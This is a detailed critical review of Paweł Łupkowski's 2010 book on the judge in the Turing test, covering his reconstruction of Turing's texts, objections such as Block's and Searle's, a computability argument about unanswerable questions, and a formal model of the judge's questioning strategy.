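# Paweł Łupkowski's "Test Turinga. Perspektywa sędziego" (2010), a book on the judge in the Turing test

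## The book and its reading of Turing's texts of 1948 to 1953

*Test Turinga. Perspektywa sędziego* ("The Turing Test: The Judge's Perspective") is a monograph of about 120 pages by the Polish logician and cognitive scientist Paweł Łupkowski (2010). In the Turing test, a judge puts written questions to a hidden player and decides from the answers whether the player is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Łupkowski focuses on what the judge can find out by asking questions and whether there is a best way to ask them.

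The book began as Łupkowski's doctoral thesis, which he wrote under the logician Andrzej Wiśniewski and defended in Lublin in 2009. The Adam Mickiewicz University press in Poznań published the revised and enlarged text in 2010. In the first chapter Łupkowski reconstructs the test from Turing's writings, and in the second he sorts the objections to it. In the third he models the judge's strategy with a formal logic of questions, and in the fourth he discusses rival tests and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

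Łupkowski complains that many authors know the test only from the 1950 paper, and that critics often attack little more than a popular idea of it, so he puts the reconstruction first. He hopes a fuller reading will show that some of the disputes are pointless.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. C may ask them anything. The man tries to make C identify them wrongly, and the woman tries to help C. The answers are typed, ideally on a teleprinter, so that C can't use voices or handwriting to tell the players apart.

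Turing then supposed that a machine takes the part of A, and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He offered this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Łupkowski's Polish text has "too ambiguous" instead of "too meaningless", which is milder because one can clarify an ambiguous question and keep it. The wording has some basis, though, since Turing also recommended his new question for its "relatively unambiguous words".

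Turing's interrogator is Łupkowski's *sędzia*, the judge.

### Łupkowski's rules and where they come from

Łupkowski draws on six texts: the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory; the 1950 paper; two talks from 1951; a BBC discussion from January 1952; and a chapter on games published in 1953. Most of the rules in the reconstruction come from the 1950 paper and the BBC discussion, and none come from the 1953 chapter.

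Łupkowski's test has two participants, one judge and one player. He bases this on a passage in the 1950 paper, where Turing remarks that people often use the game "with the player B omitted" under the name of *viva voce*, the oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC lecture that Łupkowski mistakes for an interview, Turing again imagines something like a viva voce, with typed questions and answers. Turing had already described a similar setup with chess in the 1948 report. A weak player, C, plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works through a chess program with pencil and paper, and C may find it hard to tell which of the two the opponent is. C makes moves instead of asking questions, but also faces one hidden opponent at a time. Łupkowski concludes that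 removing the third participant does not harm the test.

As in Turing's 1950 paper, the judge and the player cannot see or hear each other or exchange handwriting. The judge asks questions, and the player tries to mislead the judge by answering as a human would. Łupkowski presents this imitation as the strategy Turing thought best. Turing only assumed that it was, having just said that he had no intention "to investigate here the theory of the game". Łupkowski replaces that clause with an ellipsis when he quotes the passage. This is a pity, because his own third chapter tries to fill in what Turing left out, working from the judge's side.

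The player may use tricks. In Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952), in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, the BBC discussion, Turing allowed the machine to wait before answering and to make spelling mistakes. Łupkowski adds a line from a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, about machines that sometimes err, but Turing was talking there about simulating a mind and not about winning a game. The 1950 paper offers a closer parallel: the machine would "deliberately introduce mistakes" into its arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise unmask it. A sample dialogue in the same paper may contain such a mistake. The judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player gives 105621, which is exactly one hundred short. Łupkowski's version misprints the first number as 32957, so the error grows to 1,900 and no longer looks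 like a forgotten carry. (His player also takes fifteen minutes over a chess move that took Turing's fifteen seconds.)

Łupkowski infers from the dialogues that the judge may ask questions, such as whether the player plays chess; make statements that set up a problem for a later question, such as a description of the position on the board; and comment on the player's answers or on how the test is going. In the 1952 discussion, for example, Turing allowed a judge to tell the player that it was only pretending to be human. Turing did not list these three kinds of utterance himself, but they cover everything his judges do.

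Under the remaining rules, the judge should not be an expert on computers, and each session ends when the judge declares the player a machine or a human. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" in the 1950 paper and excluded experts outright in 1952. The test is also statistical, and here Łupkowski cites the BBC discussion, where Turing wanted each judge to give several verdicts and to meet a real human some of the time, because a judge who expected only machines would answer "machine" without thinking. Łupkowski could also have cited the 1950 paper, where Turing envisaged using several interrogators and compiling statistics on their identifications.

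### Yes/no questions and the missing player

Łupkowski also holds that the test should begin with yes/no questions and admit freer ones later. This rule matters a good deal to the rest of the book, but he has little evidence for it. He suggests that Turing had a kind of evolution in mind, in which early machines would face only the simpler questions. His evidence is a single sentence in the 1950 paper, where Turing says he is "supposing for the present" that the questions call for a yes or a no, unlike "What do you think of Picasso?"

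That sentence comes from Turing's reply to the mathematical objection, which holds that results in logic limit what any machine can answer. He has just cited his own result about questions that a given machine must get wrong or leave unanswered, and his example is whether a certain machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Such an argument needs questions with a definite right answer, so Turing sets aside questions like the one about Picasso, which have none, while he deals with the objection. "For the present" here means "for the purposes of this argument". Łupkowski's Polish phrase, *na chwilę obecną*, means roughly "at the present moment", which makes it sound as if Turing were allowing for the limitations of the machines of 1950.

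Nothing else in the texts he quotes suggests a first stage. Turing's sample questions for the machine game in the 1950 paper start with a request for a sonnet. In 1952 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite wanted to know whether he could ask the machine what it had eaten for breakfast, and Turing told him he could ask anything. The sentence does show that Turing could restrict the questions to yes and no and still think of the exchange as his game. This makes a yes/no test a reasonable simplification, and Łupkowski can cite a later test that works this way, Chris McKinstry's Minimum Intelligent Signal Test. But the simplification is Łupkowski's own, and he should not have credited it to Turing as a programme.

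Dropping the second player weakens the test more than he allows. In the three-person game, a judge who cannot tell the difference will be right about half the time, whatever his temperament, because exactly one of X and Y is the machine. With only one player, the same judge will pass every machine if he is trusting and fail every one if he is suspicious. The second player also gives the judge a human answer to the same question for comparison.

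By removing the game between a man and a woman, Łupkowski also removes the standard for passing. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), introducing a reprint of Turing's 1950 paper, points out that this game is part of the scoring, since a machine does well if judges go wrong about it as often as they do about a man posing as a woman. At the end of his reconstruction, Łupkowski lists the proportion of right and wrong identifications that should count as a pass among the open problems, but the 1950 paper contains an answer in this comparison.

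The rule about sometimes using a real human partly solves the problem. With humans among the players, one can compare how often judges call a machine human with how often they call a human human, and a judge's general leaning then affects both figures. Turing's later remarks do favour the two-person form. Łupkowski prefers it, as does Robert Harnish, who in a history of cognitive science reserves the name "Turing test" for it and calls the three-person version the imitation game. The viva voce passage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the examiner in an oral examination knows that the candidate is human and wants to learn whether the candidate understands the subject.

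Building one test out of several texts raises a more general worry. Goncalves (2020), in a doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, treats Turing's proposals of 1948 to 1952 as several different imitation tests that came out of a controversy with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. If that is right, a table of rules that takes the number of players from one text and the choice of judge from another describes a test that Turing never proposed as a whole. The core of the test, with typed questions and a machine that passes itself off as human, stays the same from 1950 on, so the objection mainly affects the details, but Łupkowski's disagreements with other readers are often about those details.

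### What a pass would show

Turing declined to define thinking. In the 1952 discussion he suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines, and said that asking whether any could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was near enough for the purpose. Łupkowski accepts this. Philosophers such as Ned Block and John Searle had read the test as an operational definition, one that ties intelligence to success in a set procedure, and had criticised it for behaviourism. Copeland finds no textual evidence for their reading. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a human's, and such a machine would fail, so success in the game cannot be what "thinking" means and is at most sufficient for it.

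Łupkowski himself proposes to regard success in the Turing test as psychologists regard intelligence C, the part of intelligence that shows up in test scores. In 1949 Donald Hebb distinguished inborn potential (intelligence A) from the ability a person has actually developed (B). Psychologists later added C, although Łupkowski credits Hebb with all three. Nobody thinks C worthless for being operational, but nobody confuses it with the ability itself either, since scores also depend on things like fear of being assessed. The comparison suits Turing's caution, but it is limited because nobody doubts that a child taking a psychologist's test has a mind.

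James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the test would be inductive evidence of thinking. We have no direct access to other people's thoughts, so we build a theory that explains their behaviour by their thinking, and further behaviour may confirm the theory or force us to revise it. Moor saw no reason why we should gain knowledge about computers any other way, and held that a pass would give adequate grounds for concluding that a computer thinks at the level of a normal adult.

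Douglas Stalker replied that Moor had left something out. (The book's bibliography dates the reply to 1976, but it appeared in the same journal volume as Moor's rejoinder of 1978.) It is true that we explain other people's behaviour by their thoughts, but Moor does not say why the behaviour should count as evidence of a mental life in the first place. Stalker's answer, as Łupkowski reports it, is that we hold this theory because it is the best one we have. That makes the reasoning an inference to the best explanation, or abduction, and Łupkowski adopts it. He borrows the pattern from the philosopher Charles Peirce; in English translation it runs:

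- A passes the Turing test.
- If A is intelligent, then A passes the Turing test.
- So we have grounds to suspect that A is intelligent.

Łupkowski admits that "grounds to suspect" may look like a retreat from what Turing offered. He thinks it matches the way Turing swapped one question for another, and that seems right.

The second premise, that intelligence implies the ability to pass the test, is harder to accept. Turing denied this when he allowed for machines that think differently from humans and would fail. Łupkowski partly recognises the problem, since he adds that at least some kind of intelligence implies the ability to pass. With that qualification the premise is plausible, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a pass gives grounds to suspect intelligence of the kind shown in human conversation.

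The strength of an abductive inference also depends on the rival explanations. Another person's thoughts are the best explanation we have of what that person does, partly because we have no wiring diagram of the brain. For a computer, there is always a rival explanation in terms of its program and circuits. Stalker's premise might therefore lead to the conclusion in the title of his reply, *Why Machines Can't Think*. Łupkowski adopts this form of inference but does not address the rival explanation. Moor's inductive version has the same problem, since he too starts from a theory meant to explain behaviour.

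### Three readings that Łupkowski rejects

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. That capacity was some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine of the day. Richard Purtill called the prediction an obvious exaggeration in 1971, and others have used it as an argument against the test. Łupkowski calls such use of Turing's guesses "a considerable abuse" (translated from the Polish). In the 1951 lecture Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely hard to guess whether a human or a machine was answering, but he added that this was only his opinion. In 1952 the mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would be a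 long time before machines stood a chance if the judge could ask anything at all. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

Łupkowski is right that a mistaken date would not make the test a bad one. Turing's estimates do not conflict either, since the first is about five minutes of questioning by an average judge and the last is about questioning without limits. Nor did Turing say that a 30 per cent rate of error would count as passing. Geoffrey Sampson confused the prediction with a standard for passing when he wrote that Turing expected some computers to pass by 2000. Sampson is still an odd choice for a list of critics, since his article is titled *In Defence of Turing*. The prediction is worth more than Łupkowski's dismissal suggests, and he himself uses it as evidence that the judge is average and the test statistical.

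**The test of gender.** Turing wrote that the machine takes the part of A, a man pretending to be a woman. Some readers conclude that the machine has to imitate a woman, and that the judge still believes the question is which player is female. Judith Genova and Jean Lassègue connect this with Turing's life and say he thought intelligence depends in some way on sex. Łupkowski answers that the wording may mislead at first, but that the viva voce passage and the later texts settle the question. Copeland has stronger evidence against this reading. Later in the 1950 paper Turing restates the game with "the part of B being taken by a man", and in 1952 he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks it "rather unlikely" that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

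This answers Genova and Lassègue, who make claims about what Turing meant, but not Susan Sterrett. By Łupkowski's own account, she argues that having the machine imitate a gender would make the test harder and more trustworthy. That could be true whatever Turing had in mind, so quotations from him can't refute it.

Robert French objected in 1990 that the test detects only human intelligence and is therefore poorly suited to finding intelligence in machines. Łupkowski replies, with Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, that Turing intended this. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could reproduce the intelligent behaviour of the human brain, so he had the machine answer as a human would. Adding further abilities to the test would spoil a fairly simple tool. Łupkowski also cites Adam Drozdek's view that computers have human intelligence built into them because humans designed them, and studies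 in which people apply ordinary social rules to programs with even modest conversational skill.

The reply accepts French's description and disputes only that it is a fault. Whether it is a fault depends on how people use the results. In the paragraph just before the one Łupkowski quotes, Turing considered this same objection, that machines may do something "which ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a human does. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does succeed in the game. That answer supports the verdict on a machine that passes but not on one that fails, so a judge who correctly identifies a machine has not thereby learned that it is unintelligent.

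## The debate on whether questioning can expose every machine

A machine that a judge takes for a human may still not be intelligent. Suppose programmers had stored a suitable reply to everything a judge could type. The machine would pass by looking up replies, and most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. Łupkowski calls this the complete conversation system argument and discusses three versions of it.

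In 1963, for his book *Summa technologiae*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, or of the cosmos, with a hundred quintillion recorded answers. (The English translation renders his *sto trylionów* as "one hundred trillion", which is a million times too few.) The vibrations of the speaker's voice start the right recording, and the machine understands nothing. Lem added that a good enough gramophone would have to hold whole sequences of conversation. He granted that nobody could build it, but thought it would be false to call it conscious, however well it behaved.

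Ned Block worked out the details for a test limited to an hour. Programmers write down every string of characters a judge could type in that time, A₁ to Aₙ, and choose one sensible reply to each, B₁ to Bₙ. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again choose one reply to each, and continue until the conversations fill the hour. This produces a tree in which every path is a possible conversation. If the judge opens with string 2,398, the machine prints reply 2,398 and looks for the judge's next message among the branches below it. Block suggested that imitating a particular person, such as his Aunt Bubbles, might make the programmers' work easier.

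In John Searle's version, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book that identifies them only by shape. The person follows the rules to answer incoming messages, and the replies look like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Łupkowski thinks the arguments of Lem, Block and Searle are equally strong against the Turing test, and he can't see why so many people single out Searle's Chinese room as the best criticism. But Lem and Block describe machines that store finished replies, while Searle's rule book could contain any program, including a short one that computes its replies.

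### Did Turing offer a definition?

Łupkowski replies that the three critics attack a definition of intelligence, though Turing never gave one. Łupkowski (2024) returned to the subject in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, a paper in the journal *Diametros* that is dated 2025 but appeared online in August 2024. He argues there that the critics take the test to define intelligence A or B, inborn potential or developed ability, when Turing was after something more like intelligence C, the test score. He also quotes a fourth version, from a 1956 preface by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, which imagines a machine with a "dictionary" of responses. The book had stressed that Lem's version came before Block's, but Shannon and McCarthy's came seven years before Lem's.

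Shannon and McCarthy wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking", so the charge fits them well. How well it fits the others depends on what one thinks the test was for, and Goncalves notes that scholars still disagree about whether Turing meant it as an experiment to decide if a machine is intelligent.

In any case, the reply does not refute Block's main point. He objected that the test "focuses on performance rather than on competence", while granting that performance is evidence of competence. These claims are consistent, although Łupkowski says in the book that Block in a sense contradicts himself. Performance can be evidence of competence and still mislead, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of fever but misleads if the patient has held the thermometer against a lamp.

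Łupkowski also needs a pass to count as evidence, because his first chapter treats it as grounds for suspecting intelligence, by inference to the best explanation. A stored tree, as in Block's machine, would be a rival explanation of the same conversation. He could instead say that a pass earns a score and nothing more. Block's machine would then be no objection, since it would deserve its score, but a pass would no longer be evidence of intelligence.

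A better answer is that the tree of possible conversations would be too large to store. A judge who had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn could still produce 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations in a hundred turns, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. When a real machine passes the test, we can therefore rule out that it used a complete stored tree. Block only needed his machine to be conceivable, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence based on the test, but not to discredit passing as evidence of intelligence. This answer doesn't work against Searle, whose rule book may be short.

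Łupkowski also has a practical argument. He cites Christopher Cherniak, who predicted in 1988 that a program modelling a whole human mind would be a huge patchwork that even its makers could not grasp as a whole. If so, we could not judge the machine's competence by looking inside it, and would still have to test what it does. That seems right, but we could recognise a table of stored replies without understanding a whole mind.

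### Subcognitive questions

Robert French thought the test was too hard. He was willing to accept that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he held that no machine would ever pass, because a judge can ask subcognitive questions. The usual human answers to these questions depend on associations that people have built up unconsciously by living as humans. French started from research on priming, which shows that people recognise the word "salt" faster after "pepper" than after "shoe" or a nonsense string. This suggests that they carry a network of links between words and are mostly unaware of it.

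French proposed a rating game to reveal these links. The judge asks the player to rate, from 0 to 10, how good a purse would be as a weapon, or how well a made-up word would work as a teddy bear's name. French thought a machine would need to have experienced the world much as we do to give human ratings. He also thought that banning such questions wouldn't help. A test limited to questions about capitals and triangles would reveal little about intelligence, and the more revealing questions, about categories and analogies, would also expose the machine.

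Peter Turney replied in 2001 with a program, PMI-IR, which took its answers from the statistics of a large collection of texts on the internet. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Asked to rate things as musical instruments from 1 to 10, the program gave a banana peel 1, a radio 4 and coconut shells 10. People ranked them in the same order. A random ordering would match theirs one time in six, so this example alone proves little, but Turney tried other questions too, and Łupkowski reports that the program did about as well as people on them. It also recognised synonyms about as well as a human candidate in the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students.

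Turney's result undermines French's inference that, because humans get these associations by living, only something that has lived like a human can have them. People leave traces of their associations in what they write, and a program can collect them. Large language models do this with far more text than Turney had. To save the claim, French would need associations that leave no usable trace in writing. The priming experiments don't provide such associations, because they measure how fast people recognise words, and a typed conversation hides most of that. Still, getting the order of three objects right doesn't show that a program would survive a long series of ratings by a judge who looks for small deviations from the human pattern.

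Stevan Harnad also holds that words get part of their meaning from interacting with the world, but he proposed testing robots on the whole of their behaviour instead of their conversation alone. Łupkowski objects that this criterion is useless in practice because Harnad never specifies what the whole of behaviour includes. Łupkowski himself keeps to written questions and uses the logic of questions to look for a limit on what a machine can answer.

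### The extended Harrah theorem

Łupkowski's own argument is related to the mathematical objection that Turing discussed in 1950. It relies on a logical result from a 2010 paper by Andrzej Wiśniewski and Jerzy Pogonowski, *Interrogatives, Recursion, and Incompleteness*, which extends a theorem of the logician David Harrah.

The theorem concerns direct answers, which are sentences that give exactly the information a question asks for, whether or not they are true. Some questions have infinitely many direct answers. Wiśniewski, in *Semantics of Questions*, treats "Which x is such that…?" this way, with one possible answer for each name in the language. "Which number is prime?" would thus have the direct answers "0 is prime", "1 is prime", "2 is prime" and so on. Here "I" stands for "infinite question", a question with infinitely many direct answers, which the book calls an ω-question.

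The debate also requires two terms from the theory of computation. A set of expressions is *recursive*, or decidable, if a mechanical procedure can determine in finitely many steps whether any given expression belongs to it. A set is *recursively enumerable*, or listable, if a mechanical procedure can list all its members and nothing else. One can confirm that an expression belongs to a listable set by waiting for it to appear in the list, but if it doesn't belong, one may wait forever. For example, the set of computer programs that eventually stop is listable, because one can run all programs side by side and write down each one that stops. It is not decidable, because no procedure can pick out all the programs that never stop.

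In the book's version, the theorem has these conditions:

- The language contains sentences and questions, and one can code both as natural numbers.
- There are infinitely many sentences, and the set of sentences is decidable.
- For every infinite decidable set of sentences, the language has a question whose direct answers are exactly those sentences.

According to the book, it follows that either no algorithm lists all the infinite questions, or there is at least one infinite question whose direct answers no algorithm lists.

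The book leaves the proof to Wiśniewski and Pogonowski, but a diagonal argument shows how such a result can be proved. Suppose one algorithm lists the questions with infinitely many direct answers as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, and another lists the direct answers to any of them. Order all sentences by code number. Let a₁ be the first answer listed for Q₁, and let b₁ be the sentence right after a₁ in the order. Then let a₂ be the first answer listed for Q₂ that comes later in the order than b₁, let b₂ be the sentence right after a₂, and so on. Each aₙ can be found because Qₙ has infinitely many answers. The set {b₁, b₂, b₃, …} is infinite, and it is decidable because its members are generated in increasing order. But it leaves out at least one direct answer to every Qₙ, namely aₙ, so it is not the set of direct answers to any question, which contradicts the third condition.

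This proof assumes a single algorithm that works for all the questions. The book requires only that each question have its own algorithm, and in that form the theorem is false. There are only countably many infinite decidable sets of sentences, so one can number them and stipulate that question *n* has set *n* as its direct answers. This language meets all three conditions. It also has an algorithm that lists its questions and, for each question, an algorithm that lists the answers. The diagonal argument shows only that no single algorithm can list the answers for every question.

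### From the theorem to the judge's victory

Łupkowski assumes that the judge and the player talk in a language that meets certain conditions, and that an algorithm can list all its questions that have infinitely many direct answers. He infers that at least one of these questions is *niedościgłe* (out of reach), meaning that no algorithm generates all its direct answers and nothing else. A machine may still have procedures that generate some of the answers. Programmers can keep adding procedures that generate others, so no single answer has to be beyond every machine, but no finite collection of such procedures will generate them all.

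That alone would not make the machine lose, since a player has to give only one suitable answer, not a complete list. Łupkowski therefore adds that the judge sets the conditions of the task. In Turing's chess example, the judge describes a position and then asks for a move, and the description determines which moves make sense. Łupkowski argues that for any direct answer, even one this machine can't generate, the judge can choose conditions that make it the right one. A machine may do well for a fixed period, but some extension of the test would always make it fail.

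Despite the gap in the theorem, Łupkowski's other assumptions still imply that every machine fails on some question under some conditions. If a machine always answered a fixed question correctly when given every possible set of conditions in turn, its replies would amount to a list of the direct answers to that question. A machine that was right about every question under all conditions would therefore be the single algorithm that the diagonal argument rules out. But different machines may fail on different questions, so there need not be one question that they all fail on. Turing made a similar point about the mathematical objection in 1950, when he said that one might triumph over a particular machine but not over all machines at once.

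*Turing Interrogative Games* (2011), which Łupkowski wrote with Wiśniewski, turns the argument into a game. In each round the judge sets a condition and asks a question, and the machine loses the whole game if it gives a wrong answer or none. The judge decides when to stop. Łupkowski and Wiśniewski conclude that "a machine always loses to an interrogator stubborn enough", whether or not it thinks, and they call this The Trap. They add that if their conditions do not hold, a machine's success need not be a convincing argument that it thinks.

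Łupkowski draws two conclusions. First, the test does not separate machines from humans. "Machine" in the argument means anything that uses only algorithms, so humans are machines too if their minds work that way. At best the test separates systems that use only algorithms from systems that go beyond them. Second, the judge is never justified in giving the verdict "human". However many good answers the player has given, it may be a machine that has not yet been asked the question it will fail. Łupkowski considers this more serious than the fact that nobody can predict how long it will take to expose a machine.

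The second consequence holds only if a verdict must be certain to be justified. Turing wanted statistics on right and wrong identifications, and a judge needs no more certainty to make these identifications than we usually have about other people.

### How strong is the argument?

Łupkowski admits that his assumptions about the language are strong, and explains that they guarantee the player large capabilities, but they also guarantee its defeat. A machine can list the direct answers to an ordinary which-question by substituting one name after another, but the requirement that every infinite decidable set of sentences has its own question causes difficulty. An obvious way to meet this requirement is to allow questions like "Which of the sentences printed by this program is true?" for any program. A single algorithm can then list the direct answers to any such question by running its program,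 and it follows from the diagonal argument that no algorithm lists the questions with infinitely many direct answers. Łupkowski excludes this case by assumption.

One could also give up the requirement and accept that some decidable sets of sentences have no corresponding question. In *Propositions, Possible Worlds, and Recursion*, Wiśniewski (2011) similarly accepts that, under natural assumptions, some decidable sets of possible worlds correspond to no sentence of a language.

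Even if the assumptions hold, the judge still has to find a question on which the machine fails, and the proof establishes that there is one without identifying it. A patient judge could eventually reach it by working through all the questions and conditions in order, but would also have to recognise that the answer was wrong. Anyone with an algorithm for checking answers could use it to give them, by trying sentences in order until one passed. No algorithm gives all the right answers, so none can check them all either, and a judge who could always recognise a wrong answer would have to be able to do more than a machine can. Łupkowski finds it surprising that Sato and Ikegami, in a 2004 paper on undecidability in the imitation game, model the judge as a Turing machine, but his own argument depends on the judge being able to do something that such a machine can't.

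The machine may also fail by computing forever. The judge then sees a player who has not answered yet, and Turing allowed players to take their time.

Humans probably wouldn't do better. Even if human thought goes beyond algorithms, people don't answer every question correctly, and a wrong answer exposes a machine only if a human would have answered correctly. Łupkowski's player must also give direct answers, while people often say that they don't know or would rather not try. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player asked for a sonnet declines, saying that it never could write poetry. A human could easily give this reply, but Łupkowski's rules would count it as a failure.

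The argument does not apply to a test of fixed length. In an hour a judge can type only finitely many different messages, and for any finite set of questions and conditions there is a table of right answers, even if nobody knows how to compile it. Block's tree is such a table. In the book Łupkowski says only that the theorem raises doubts about complete conversation systems, and concedes that it does not apply to them directly, because these machines react to all sorts of remarks and not just to questions. In the *Diametros* paper Łupkowski goes further and says that the arguments rely on the mistaken idea of a complete question–answer system. But Block's machine only has to last an hour. The defence also creates a problem for supporters of the test, because without a time limit the theorem would count against a thinking machine as much as against one that only replays stored answers.

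Out-of-reach questions also cannot arise in a test made up of yes/no questions, because each has only two direct answers. A machine may still get such questions wrong, as Turing's result about machines implies, but the extended Harrah theorem does not apply to them. Łupkowski nevertheless recommends starting with yes/no questions and builds his model of the judge's strategy on them.

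## The 2010 model of the judge's questioning strategy

In his third chapter, Łupkowski asks who should judge a Turing test and whether there is a best way for the judge to ask questions. Others had written a good deal about the first problem, but he found almost nothing on the second.

### Who should judge

Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), complained that Turing never says how to choose the judge. An expert on intelligent machines might know of problems that machines get right and people get wrong, and could use them to expose even a very intelligent machine. A judge who had never encountered any technology might think a radio was intelligent. Turing had ruled out experts, which addresses the first problem but not the second.

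Block's evidence came from the Loebner contest, an annual competition in which programs try to pass as human. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human. ELIZA is a simple program that looks for key words and turns the user's sentences into questions. The organisers had recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and forbidden trick questions. Block, a referee, admits that the referees failed to enforce the ban, but this made little difference because most of the judges didn't know how to ask trick questions. One judge got a garbled reply by ending a complaint with "aren't you?", which the program's rules for swapping "you" and "me" couldn't handle.

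One could require the judge to be good at thinking about thinking. Block replies that this would ruin the test as a definition of intelligence, since the definition would then mention thinking. Łupkowski doesn't regard the test as a definition, so he could accept the requirement. But he needs a pass to be evidence of intelligence, and a pass is poor evidence if the judge would be fooled by a radio.

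Loebner recommended journalists, whom he considered intelligent and inquisitive. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) describes the third contest, where the paper's editor and seven other people from the media served as judges. Some of the competing programmers criticised the choice. Robby Garner, for example, wanted judges who were a representative sample of society. Programmers also admitted designing some of their tricks for the judges they expected to face. Garner countered another kind of trick with the Turing Hub, a program that passes messages between judges and players in a uniform format, so that judges attend to what a player writes and not to how the text appears on the screen.

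A judge's suspicion matters as well as the judge's knowledge. Michael Mauldin's program ChatterBot did not do especially well in the Loebner contest, but by Łupkowski's account it did much better in TinyMUD, an online text adventure where it posed as one of the players. Players there expected every character to be human. Mauldin suggested that this "unsuspecting Turing test" might be more accurate. But players who never wonder whether a character is human haven't judged whether it is. ChatterBot only had to avoid raising suspicion, which is easier than answering someone who is already suspicious.

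Stuart Watt published a draft protocol in 2009 to make the choice of judge matter less. It contains fourteen prompts from which any judge could work out questions, including whether the player answers in real time, has common sense, can show emotion, and attributes mental states to others. The protocol also covers the length of the test and whether the judge may consult a computer expert. Watt drew on earlier literature and on a survey about the signs of intelligence, in which autonomy, responsiveness, goal-directedness and communicativeness ranked highest. Łupkowski likes the idea but notes that Watt gives too few details for anyone to check the survey. He also notes that a standard protocol would shift the problem from choosing judges to choosing questions.

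### The test as a game

Łupkowski models the test as a game between a player (the "prover") and a judge (the "verifier"). The player begins by claiming to be human. In each round the judge asks a question and the player answers it, and after finitely many rounds the judge accepts or rejects the claim. The judge wins by identifying the player correctly and otherwise loses, so a draw is impossible. The model treats the player as a black box because how the player produces the answers is irrelevant.

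Łupkowski adds that the player must be "sincere", meaning that the answers must agree with what the player knows. He presents this as following from the rule that the player must answer as a human would, but for a machine the two rules conflict. A machine that deliberately gets a sum wrong, as Turing allowed, answers like a human but contradicts what it knows. The machine also can't follow both rules if the judge asks whether it is human.

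### How one question leads to another

The judge needs a plan for asking questions, which Łupkowski takes from Inferential Erotetic Logic ("erotetic" means "about questions"). Logicians who study questions have mostly examined their structure and their relation to answers. In *Questions and Inferences*, Wiśniewski (2001) focuses instead on inferences that involve questions, such as going from a question one wants to settle to another that would help settle it.

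The central relation is *erotetic implication*. A question Q implies a question Q₁, given a set of premises, if two conditions hold:

- If the premises are true and Q has a true direct answer, then Q₁ has a true direct answer too.
- Each direct answer to Q₁, together with the premises, narrows down the direct answers to Q among which a true one must lie.

An *erotetic search scenario* is a branching plan made up of such steps. According to Wiśniewski (2017), in *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, its purpose is to model problem-solving by decomposition, in which one splits a problem into simpler ones whose solutions together solve the first. Łupkowski's example is the question of whether some system, S, works properly. He assumes two premises: S works properly if and only if it has the right architecture and is stable, and it is stable if and only if it has passed its tests. The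 plan is then:

1. Find out whether S has the right architecture. If it doesn't, S does not work properly, and the search ends.
2. If it does, find out whether S has passed its tests. If it has, S is stable and works properly. If it hasn't, S is not stable and does not work properly.

The full scenario also contains intermediate questions that nobody has to answer. One can't go directly from "Does S work properly?" to "Does S have the right architecture?", because a "yes" to the architecture question leaves both answers to the first question possible, which violates the second condition. Łupkowski therefore inserts a question with four possible answers: S has the right architecture and is stable, has the right architecture but isn't stable, is stable but lacks the right architecture, or has neither property. Each answer settles whether S works properly, and learning about the architecture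 reduces the four possibilities to two.

This limits one of the advantages he claims for these scenarios, that every question brings the judge closer to answering the first one. Each question narrows down the answers to an earlier question in the chain, but not always to the first. Someone who learns that S has the right architecture still can't rule out either answer to "Does S work properly?"

Two properties of the scenarios matter for the Turing test. The first is the *golden path theorem*. If the first question has a true direct answer and all the premises are true, then the scenario contains at least one path on which every statement is true, every question has a true direct answer, and the last step is a true answer to the first question. Suppose S has the right architecture but has failed its tests. The golden path then goes through the answers "yes" and "no" to the conclusion "S does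 not work properly". An inspector who answers each question correctly stays on this path, but one who misreads the test report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

The second is *embedding*, which means replacing a question in a scenario with a scenario for answering that question. This is allowed under certain conditions. For example, an inspector who doesn't know whether S has passed its tests could insert a scenario for finding out. The enlarged scenario relies on the premises of both scenarios, so the golden path theorem applies only if all of them are true.

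### Two strategies for the judge

The judge's first question is whether the player is human, and the premises express the judge's beliefs about being human. Łupkowski describes two ways to set up these premises.

In one strategy, the judge has a list of conditions, B₁ to Bₙ. Each is sufficient for being human, and every human meets at least one. The judge checks the conditions in order and gives the verdict "human" as soon as the player meets one. If the player meets none, the verdict is "machine".

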